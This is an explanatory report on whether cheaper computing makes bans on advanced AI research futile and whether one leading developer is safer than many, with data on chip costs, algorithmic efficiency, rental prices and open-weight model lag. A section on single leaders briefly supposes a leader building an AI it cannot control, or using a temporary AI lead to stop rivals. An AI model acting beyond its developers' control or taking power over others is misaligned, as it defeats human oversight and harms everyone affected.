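# Whether cheaper hardware defeats bans on AI research, and whether one leading developer is safer than many

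## The two claims and how they fit together

Campaigners, researchers and some governments have proposed banning or limiting the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Training a powerful AI system takes a very large number of specialised chips, which a state can in principle find and count. A common objection, which this report calls the futility claim, is that computing gets cheaper every year, so a ban will fail once ordinary people can afford enough of it to train such a system. People who make this objection often add what this report calls the single-leader claim, that since somebody will build these systems anyway, one company far ahead of the rest is safer than a world in which many people can build them.

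Both claims appear within a few lines of each other in the comments on *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a January 2018 post on the forum LessWrong. ("X-risk" means existential risk, here the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future.) One commenter thought a ban politically impossible, but expected that if governments enacted and enforced one, it would prevent the dangers of unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The first objection below that comment was that hardware will keep improving, so people with less and less skill will have the power of a supercomputer. The conclusion drawn from this was that it is better that "a single company stays ahead in the race" than that somebody might build a "seed-AI", a system able to improve itself, in a basement.

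The next objection was that a ban would be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons need large industrial plants that inspectors can track, but computers and mathematics are cheap and available everywhere, so a secret AI project "would be trivial to conceal". At most, a state could ban publishing, which would delay the danger without removing it. Anyone who complied voluntarily would give the first-mover advantage, the lasting benefit of building a technology first, to institutions that care less about ethics. On this view, a ban makes powerful AI slightly less likely to appear, and much less likely to be aligned if it does.

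### What it takes to build a model and to run one

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises modern AI as machine learning systems using computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data. What learns is usually a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training the network processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. The result is, in effect, a very long file of numbers. Using that file, for instance to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

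Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines a FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers handle decimals. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps records of AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip used as a standard for comparing others, can do roughly a quadrillion operations a second, so a single H100 running at full speed would need some 16,000 years to complete that run. Developers therefore connect many thousands of chips. The largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and capital costs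 of $35 billion.

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls for two reasons. Engineers make chips that do more computation per dollar (hardware price-performance), and researchers find training methods that need less computation (algorithmic efficiency). The forum objection mentioned only the chips. Meanwhile, the leading developers keep spending more. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Matching last year's models is therefore getting cheaper even as training a leading model gets more expensive, and people who argue about whether AI is becoming "cheap" sometimes mean different things.

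Developers can also avoid the cost of training altogether by using open-weight models, whose weights have been published so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. A group that could never afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system from scratch can start from one of these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall such a model after release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that they can run it where no one is monitoring.

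### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the reasoning behind the two claims looks like this:

1. The compute needed to train a model to a given ability gets cheaper.
2. In time, the compute that a small group or one person can afford will be enough to build a dangerous system.
3. A ban cannot reach actors that small.
4. Therefore a ban only delays dangerous systems.
5. A leading developer well ahead of the rest would take more care than the many would.
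6. Therefore a single leader is safer than a ban that fails, and safer than diffuse access, in which many independent actors can build or freely use powerful models.

The claim that costs are falling is empirical and can be checked against records of chip prices and training runs. Few people on either side doubt the trend. But costs fall because people do research on chips and algorithms, and a ban can cover that research too. Article VIII of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would restrict advances in making AI chips, along with training methods designed for consumer hardware. A ban that broad would slow the fall in costs that critics expect to defeat it, though price records can't show by how much.

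Whether cheap compute will one day be enough to build something dangerous is an empirical question about the future. The evidence is indirect and consists of how long other developers have taken to match each new ability of the leaders, and on what budgets. Advocates of a ban concede on the book's website, in answer to the objection *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, that the period in which AI takes enormous computing power to build "won't last forever". They propose forbidding individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s and banning the research as well. Advocates and critics of a ban can therefore hold the same belief about cheap computing and draw opposite conclusions from it.

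The sharpest disagreement is over the third step, that a ban cannot reach small actors. The answer depends partly on facts and partly on how a ban is designed, and the evidence comes from detailed proposals for bans and from the history of other banned technologies that became cheaper. The remark about concealment is less convincing now for the largest systems. A data centre with more than a gigawatt of power capacity has the kind of industrial footprint that the commenter thought was unique to nuclear weapons, and Epoch AI estimates that five companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things for inspectors to check.

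The remark holds up better for small systems. According to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett both fear that enforcing a long ban would take a global police state, because research would move to laxer countries and better algorithms would eventually bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, to a personal computer. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What could a policy banning AGI look like* suggested that the controls might then have to include inspectors in every chip factory, home computers reduced to terminals, and a state licence to write software. Few would call that workable, and if nothing milder would do, the futility claim would be close to right in practice.

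Many advocates of a ban are asking for delay, so the conclusion that a ban "only delays" is weaker than it sounds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to postpone AI far beyond human ability until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. If a ban held for twenty years and then collapsed, someone who wanted that time for safety research would consider it a success, even though it would be a failure by the standard of the futility claim.

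The remaining question is whether the leader would be more careful than its competitors. Evidence comes from how leading developers have behaved so far and from game-theoretic models of how competitors behave in a race. But the question is only partly empirical. A developer might be very careful about accidents and much less careful about how it uses its own power, and how to weigh the two depends on what one fears.

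### Why a failed ban does not make a single leader safe

Even if the futility claim is correct and every possible ban fails, it does not follow that one leading company is safe. That company may build a system it cannot control, or control it and use it badly. Others in the 2018 thread raised both possibilities. One warned that trying to be first means joining a race, which leaves no time to make the system safe. Another observed that an AI faithfully aligned to one group could still cause a disaster if the group were, say, a suicide cult.

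Much also depends on how far ahead "well ahead" is. The 2018 post quotes a dialogue in which one character estimates that a careful project needs at least two more years than a careless one, or 50% more time, whichever is less. The figure is a guess, and the character calls it very optimistic. By that estimate, if a careless team needs two years, a careful one needs three, so the leader can take the extra year only if its nearest careless rival is at least a year behind. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On those numbers, a leader could not count on having the time assumed in the single-leader claim.

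Computing keeps getting cheaper after the leading developer reaches a dangerous ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every actor, including the biggest spender, gets more from the same budget. The leader therefore reaches a dangerous ability first and has moved well beyond it by the time the next developer gets there. But others do get there, and eventually so does someone working in a basement. If the ability is dangerous no matter who has it, a lead only changes the order in which people acquire it.

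So the argument also requires the leader to turn a temporary lead into lasting protection, a premise the forum version leaves out. Another commenter in the thread imagined having the only "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, for six months, and asked, "can you save the world rather than end it?" The commenter admitted that safety researchers avoid saying such things in public because it sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

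The leader might spend those months building defences against whatever the latecomers do. Or it might stop them from building anything dangerous, which would mean enforcing a ban on the same small actors that bans supposedly cannot reach. Perhaps a company with a very advanced AI could do what governments cannot, but that is a separate claim about the AI's abilities, and cheap hardware doesn't support it.

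Someone could also believe that one leading developer is safer than many without believing that cheaper hardware defeats bans. They might think a ban perfectly enforceable and still prefer to license a single developer and forbid the rest.

### Three things that go by the name of a ban

The 2018 commenters spoke of an "AI ban" without saying what it would forbid. The term could refer to at least three policies, and cheaper computing threatens each differently.

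A research ban prohibits work that makes general AI systems more capable. People can keep using existing chatbots and coding tools, and open-weight models stay on the computers that hold them. Advocates want a ban because, as *Why a research ban* on the book's website puts it, better algorithms are "just as deadly as better hardware". The same page estimates, without offering data, that outlawing the publication of new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and it leaves the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. The ban's weak point is secret research, since a good idea may need very little equipment, though cheaper chips do make it easier to test one unnoticed.

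A training limit forbids only training runs above a stated number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose 10²⁴. The limit still allows smaller training runs, inference and, unless another rule covers it, all research on algorithms. It is far easier to check than a research ban because large runs need conspicuous quantities of chips. But as algorithms become more efficient, developers can train a more capable model under the same limit each year, so Scher and colleagues pair their limit with restrictions on research. Some FLOP thresholds are not bans. Epoch AI notes that the European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

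A pause is a ban or limit that is meant to be temporary. Falling hardware prices hardly threaten a six-month pause, because hardware in someone's basement cannot catch up with a data centre that quickly. But unless the rules also cover chip factories, computing power builds up during the pause, and this hardware overhang could allow a sudden jump in ability once training resumes. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists that jump among the arguments against a short pause. It also lists a worry close to the forum's point about first movers, that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause would hurt them and help the others. On the other side, it counts the extra time for safety research as a real benefit.

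By the summer of 2026, the AI industry was having this argument too. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, and they accepted that no company could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Those who fear a unilateral slowdown give a reply similar to the one on the forum in 2018. They say it would give the lead to China, whose open-weight models are catching up and putting advanced abilities beyond the control of any one company or government.

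## What it costs to train a model of a given ability, and how that is changing

The cost of training a model to a given ability is the number of operations required multiplied by the price per operation. Research lowers both. But the price also depends on demand for chips, which was so high in 2026 that renting an old chip became more expensive even as chip design and training methods kept improving.

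### What a dollar of chips buys

Computing can get cheaper even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip, the H100, did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the speeds and prices of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Computation per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 33% a year. For the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40% a year, though the small sample widened the interval to 1.54 to 3.13 years. A long-run rate of about 37% a year falls between these estimates.

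A newer series from Epoch AI covers the AI chips that companies sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the chips sold, across 24 types, by what buyers spent on them in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives the same rate.

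Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then began roughly doubling each year after buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. The 49% figure therefore depends a good deal on the period measured, which was twelve quarters with one big change of chip generation. The long-run rate is safer to project because it is less affected by the timing of a single generation.

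Small buyers may also get less performance per dollar than average. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, a price no outsider could get. Buyers in restricted markets do much worse. The H20, Nvidia's chip for China, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, a gap that would take nearly three years to close if performance per dollar improved by 49% a year.

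Chip designers have also gained speed by having chips calculate with less precise numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers found that their models still worked. But number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so there is little left to gain. Epoch AI's two series leave out the gains from lower precision. The older one compares chips at 32-bit precision, and the newer one multiplies each chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. Training costs therefore fell faster in the past decade than either series shows.

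*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only the chips that most firms use for AI, from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit calculations and every 1.67 years for 32-bit ones, while their release prices doubled about every five years. Speed per dollar therefore rose by roughly 32% to 41% a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run figures.

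Memory improved much more slowly. A chip needs memory to hold the model's weights and feed them to the processor, which does no useful work while it waits for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and speed of a chip's memory doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years. By the same rough division, a dollar bought 7% more memory each year, even before memory became scarce.

### How much computation a given ability needs

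Progress in algorithms is harder to measure because nobody sells them by the unit. Researchers estimate how much less compute a model needs today to match an older one. If it needs a third as much after a year, efficiency has tripled. This estimate includes the effect of better training data, so Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

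Ho describes two ways to measure how fast the training compute needed for a given ability falls. One is to pick a level of ability, such as a benchmark score, find the models that each reached it with less compute than any before, and calculate the rate of decline. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates ability, training compute and release date across many systems.

Both methods rely on little data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so a trend may depend on a handful of models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models alone implies that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Estimates from statistical models also depend on their assumptions. One of Ho's papers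 assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, showed that dropping this assumption might make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the computation needed to train a language model to a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A later recalculation gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for that factor.

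The highest estimate in the debate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Scher supports a ban and led the draft agreement that would limit training to 10²⁴ FLOP. He drew trend lines through models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. An average weighted by his own judgement was 60 times a year, and the median line gave 16. He expected about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

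Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after someone has shown that the ability is possible. The futility claim depends on this rate, because the person in the basement is a latecomer. But latecomers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. Estimates of catch-up count the compute used to train the small model but usually leave out the teacher's. If a ban stopped anyone from training better teachers, latecomers could still copy the existing ones but would soon have no new ones to copy.

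Ho's best guess is a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though Ho warns that this guess could easily change. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gives a lower estimate of about 1.6 times a year if the data and model size stay the same.

The prices companies charge for using models offer a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (2025), also from Gundlach's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. When the group looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the price fell by a factor of about 3 a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post. The post compares this with an Epoch AI estimate and with a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,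 and the three nearly match.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a low price for running a model doesn't mean that training it took little compute. A developer can spend heavily on training a small model that is then very cheap to run. The price of using models has also kept falling, and in September 2026 David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI put the drop at a factor of 13 in a year.

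A threefold yearly fall in the cost of training a model of a given ability looks like a cautious estimate, and a tenfold fall is quite plausible. The cost may fall 60-fold in a good year for developers copying what others have done, but it would be odd to project that rate very far ahead.

### Advances that pay off only at large scale

Ho points out that the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look different enough to explain these figures. The models came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency rises tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. Better data probably explains a good part of that gain. Some advances may also save a great deal of compute in large training runs but hardly any in small ones.

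Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same score. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after adding improvements from other people's research.

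They then trained models of several sizes with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one that took larger runs. When they extended the trend to the training runs of 2023, they found that 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the move to the transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data.

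If this is right, people with little compute have gained much less from research than the big companies have. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5 times a year, not much faster than chips improved. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small models at two sizes and found a similar split. Advances that help at every scale improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times, while those that depend on scale made the smaller models worse. They still concluded that limits on hardware could not stop all progress, because advances that help at every scale would continue.

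This gives supporters of a ban only limited reassurance, because the experiments were tiny. The MIT group's LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Eight H100s, about as many as ban advocates would let an individual own without monitoring, can perform around 10²³ FLOP in a year at 40% of their peak speed, which is a million times more. The transformer's advantage should already be very large at 10²³ FLOP, but nobody has run the comparison at that size. Ho also objects that the group extrapolated across five orders of magnitude and did not test the gains from better data or post-training.

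### The shortage of 2026

Most people who train models at modest scale rent their chips, so rents matter more to them than Nvidia's prices. Rents fell for years. A one-year contract for an H100 cost between $2.70 and $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, gets these figures by surveying more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies. Analysts expected the newer Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down further.

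Instead, the typical one-year rate for renting an H100 rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. That is a rise of almost 40% in five months for a chip more than three years old. Cloud companies had no H100s left to rent by the hour, and existing customers refused to give theirs up. The firm attributes the demand to AI agents that write software, image and video generation, and the growing popularity of open-weight models.

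Memory made the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for common types of memory in early 2026 to be four to five times what they were a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new data centres, which kept more chips off the market. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make almost all of it. Epoch AI considers this memory perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production as of late 2025.

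Rents kept rising after March. An H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures in the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

H100 rents rose 35% between January and late October, according to the latest figures from the data firm Ornn, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents rose 160% for the newer H200 and 120% for the Blackwell B200. Even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. Trackers' figures for the B200 differ widely, with Silicon Data showing a rise of only about 15% by August, but every tracker shows H100 rents rising.

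The Chinese market was calmer by then. One provider was asking about 14.6 yuan (roughly $2) an hour per H100 on a five-year lease. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported no change in its rental indices for four trading days.

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher's draft agreement, takes about 700,000 hours of H100 time at 40% of peak speed. Renting those hours cost roughly $1.2 million at the October 2025 rate and would cost $2.1 million at $3 an hour. But if training methods become three times as efficient in a year, reaching the same ability takes only a third of the hours and costs about $700,000, even at $3 an hour.

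If training methods became 3 times as efficient over the year, someone renting H200s at 160% more than in January would still have paid slightly less to train a model of the same ability. At Gundlach's figure of 1.6 times, they would have paid about 60% more. So for someone with a small budget, the cost of training a model of a given ability can stop falling for a year or more.

Better algorithms may be partly causing the shortage. If they let an old chip do more useful work, more people want to rent it, and its price rises. *Какая амортизация GPU?* offers this as one explanation and compares it to the Jevons effect, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total demand for it.

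Epoch AI's price-performance series doesn't capture any of this, because it ends in December 2025 and uses one representative purchase price for nearly every chip, regardless of later changes in the market. It measures how much engineers have improved the chips, so it is suitable for a ten-year projection but not for a 2026 budget.

### How fast $100 million becomes $1 million

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today. Hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.37 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, so the cost falls by a factor of 4.11 a year. After *t* years the cost is $100 million divided by 4.11 to the power *t*, which is about $1.4 million after three years.

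If algorithms stopped improving and only chips got better, the model would still cost $39 million after three years and about $4.3 million after ten. A hundredfold fall in cost would take 14.6 years with hardware progress alone, compared with 3.3 years with both kinds of progress. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress, with hardware improving by a factor of 1.37 a year in each case. The last column gives the time until one person with some savings could pay for the training run.

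| Algorithmic improvement per year | Cost after three years | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $39 million | 14.6 | 29.3 |
| 1.6 times | $9.5 million | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| 3 times | $1.4 million | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | $39,000 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 60 times | $180 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The last row is there mainly as a warning that its rate can't hold for long. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $180 in three years, which nobody should expect.

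The 2018 forum objection was about hardware, but hardware accounts for the smaller part of the fall in the cost of training a model of a given ability. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they account for 78% of the fall on a logarithmic scale, and if they improve tenfold, 88%. At the threefold rate, the cost would fall a hundredfold in 3.3 years. That would take 4.2 years if a government froze chip technology but allowed research on algorithms, and more than 14 if it stopped the research but let chips keep improving. Even with hardware improving at the recent rate of 49% a year, it would take 11.5 years without the research.

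A research ban that really stopped algorithmic progress would prevent most of the decline in training costs that critics expect to defeat it. The faster algorithms are improving, the more such a ban would achieve. Even the highest estimates of algorithmic progress therefore don't show that every ban is hopeless. They imply that a ban covering only chips or large training runs would be much less effective, which is the best reason to include research.

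The same sums show how quickly better algorithms would weaken a limit on training alone. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match Grok 4, the largest known training run, in a little under six years. At 10 times a year, it would take less than three. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) argues on similar grounds that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Without them, governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

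Stopping algorithmic research completely would be difficult. If secret or foreign research still made algorithms 1.3 times more efficient each year, the hundredfold fall in cost would take eight years, much longer than 3.3 but much shorter than 14.6. Methods already published would also remain available, so a group using old methods when the ban began could keep getting more efficient for some time by adopting newer ones from the literature.

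### What past trends leave open

These calculations assume steady rates, but a slowdown would not be surprising. Chip factories already work close to the scale of single atoms. Some chips are nearly as large as current equipment can print in one piece, so Nvidia's newest designs join two pieces together. Gains from lower precision are almost exhausted, and memory is improving slowly. Still, a slowdown might be temporary, since price-performance was nearly flat in 2023 and early 2024 and then improved again within a year.

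It is uncertain how much restrictions would slow algorithmic progress. If large gains need large training runs, limiting those runs would slow progress even without a research ban, because nobody could test which new ideas work at scale. But Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Most proposals for a ban would let people keep running the models they already have. OpenAI is already seeing signs of AI doing such research in the development of Codex, its coding tool. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that contributors completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

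It is also unclear whether chips would keep improving under a ban. Every price series comes from a period in which AI companies were buying as many chips as they could get. Leading developers' spending on training has been growing 3.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, which has given chipmakers both the money and a strong incentive to improve AI chips. A ban that cut this demand would leave them with less of both, though games and scientific computing would still need faster chips. The hardware-only figure of 14.6 years could then be too low.

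In the first years, however, lower demand could make computing cheaper for small buyers, even if chips did not improve. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. If a ban left many of those with nothing legal to train and nobody collected them, their owners would rent or sell them for whatever they could get.

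## How fast abilities spread from leading developers to others

Falling training costs help the company with the largest budget as well as individuals with small budgets. The 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which distinguishes the access effect from the performance effect, describes this with a small mathematical model. In the model, hardware turns an investment of *i* dollars into *b* operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance, *p*. Performance means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word.

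*b* = *h*(*i*)

*p* = *a*(*b*) = *a*(*h*(*i*))

The function *h* is hardware price-performance, and *a* is algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time, so next year the same *i* buys a larger *b*, and the same *b* gives a higher *p*. The access effect is the resulting fall in the *i* needed for a given *p*, and the performance effect is the rise in *p* for a given *i*.

Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* works through an example in which a large company that trains the most advanced models, a smaller firm and an individual each have a constant budget. A model gains some ability X once its performance passes a threshold, and at first none of the three can afford to train a model that reaches it. After one round of improvements in chips and algorithms, the large company can, and for a while it is the only one with X.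 After a second round, the smaller firm can too, but by then the large company may have reached an even more dangerous ability, Y. After a third round, the individual can also afford to train a model with X.

The paper doesn't date these rounds, but cost trends suggest how far apart they might be. Suppose the three budgets are $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, and the cost of a fixed ability falls by a factor of 4.11 a year (the long-run rate for chips combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms). The smaller firm would then reach X 3.3 years after the large company, and the individual 3.3 years after that. The lag in years is the logarithm of the ratio between two budgets divided by the logarithm of 4.11, so it depends on that ratio and not on the size of the budgets. A firm with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 1.6 years behind.

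### What widens a lead and what closes it

Leading developers' spending on training has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. By the same arithmetic, each further year of such growth adds more than ten months to the lag of anyone whose budget stays flat. They would still acquire the leader's old abilities, but only about half as fast as the leader did.

Secrecy also widens a lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods reach rivals only when someone leaks them, employees change jobs or another company makes the same discovery. Some leaders also have lower costs because they design their own chips.

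A developer's lead shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so even the richest company can't do much better than a student. If a dangerous ability has a ceiling like that, latecomers will eventually reach it too. A leader also loses some of its lead if it slows down to make its models safe. This is a problem for the claim that a single leader is safer, because the leader is supposed to use its lead to take more time over safety.

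The model assumes that people can use only what they have trained themselves. But a leading developer can publish the weights of its AI system, or a competitor, a state or a terrorist group can steal them, and whoever obtains them gets the ability without paying for the training. Some dangerous systems may also be inexpensive to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, so the first developer to reach a dangerous ability in biology might be quite small.

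### How far behind the followers are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

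The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, with little apparent trend.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier record holders on an index that combines many benchmarks. It counted the open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher raised the lag to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates separately that leading models have gained about 14 points a year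 since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months, so four months is a rather low estimate of the lag.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data on how long a task takes a person when models complete it successfully 50% of the time. By its calculation, that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, the gap would close.

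Among companies with closed models, none had a large lead in May 2026, at least in released models. In Epoch AI's data from that month, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of each other, with overlapping margins of error. That gap represents less than four months of progress.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models is also largely a lag between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, almost three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

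The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds a wider gap between the two countries. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Its method comes from exam scoring. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends on the difference between them:

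P(solved) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which gave each model a single score. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, which came out a day before DeepSeek's model, scored 460 points higher, meaning its odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high.

### Why test scores flatter the followers

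DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that developers could not have trained on. The scores vary widely from test to test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 81% | 74% |
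| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, unpublished) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matches GPT-5.5 on well-known public exams but falls far behind on the last three tests, which DeepSeek's report left out. Developers can train towards a public benchmark, sometimes without meaning to. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

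The published lags also compare only models that companies have released. Leading developers keep some models back for safety or commercial reasons, so their real lead is probably longer. A three-month lag means that open models have so far matched closed models that are three months old. Matching today's best model could take longer than three months if the next step is harder.

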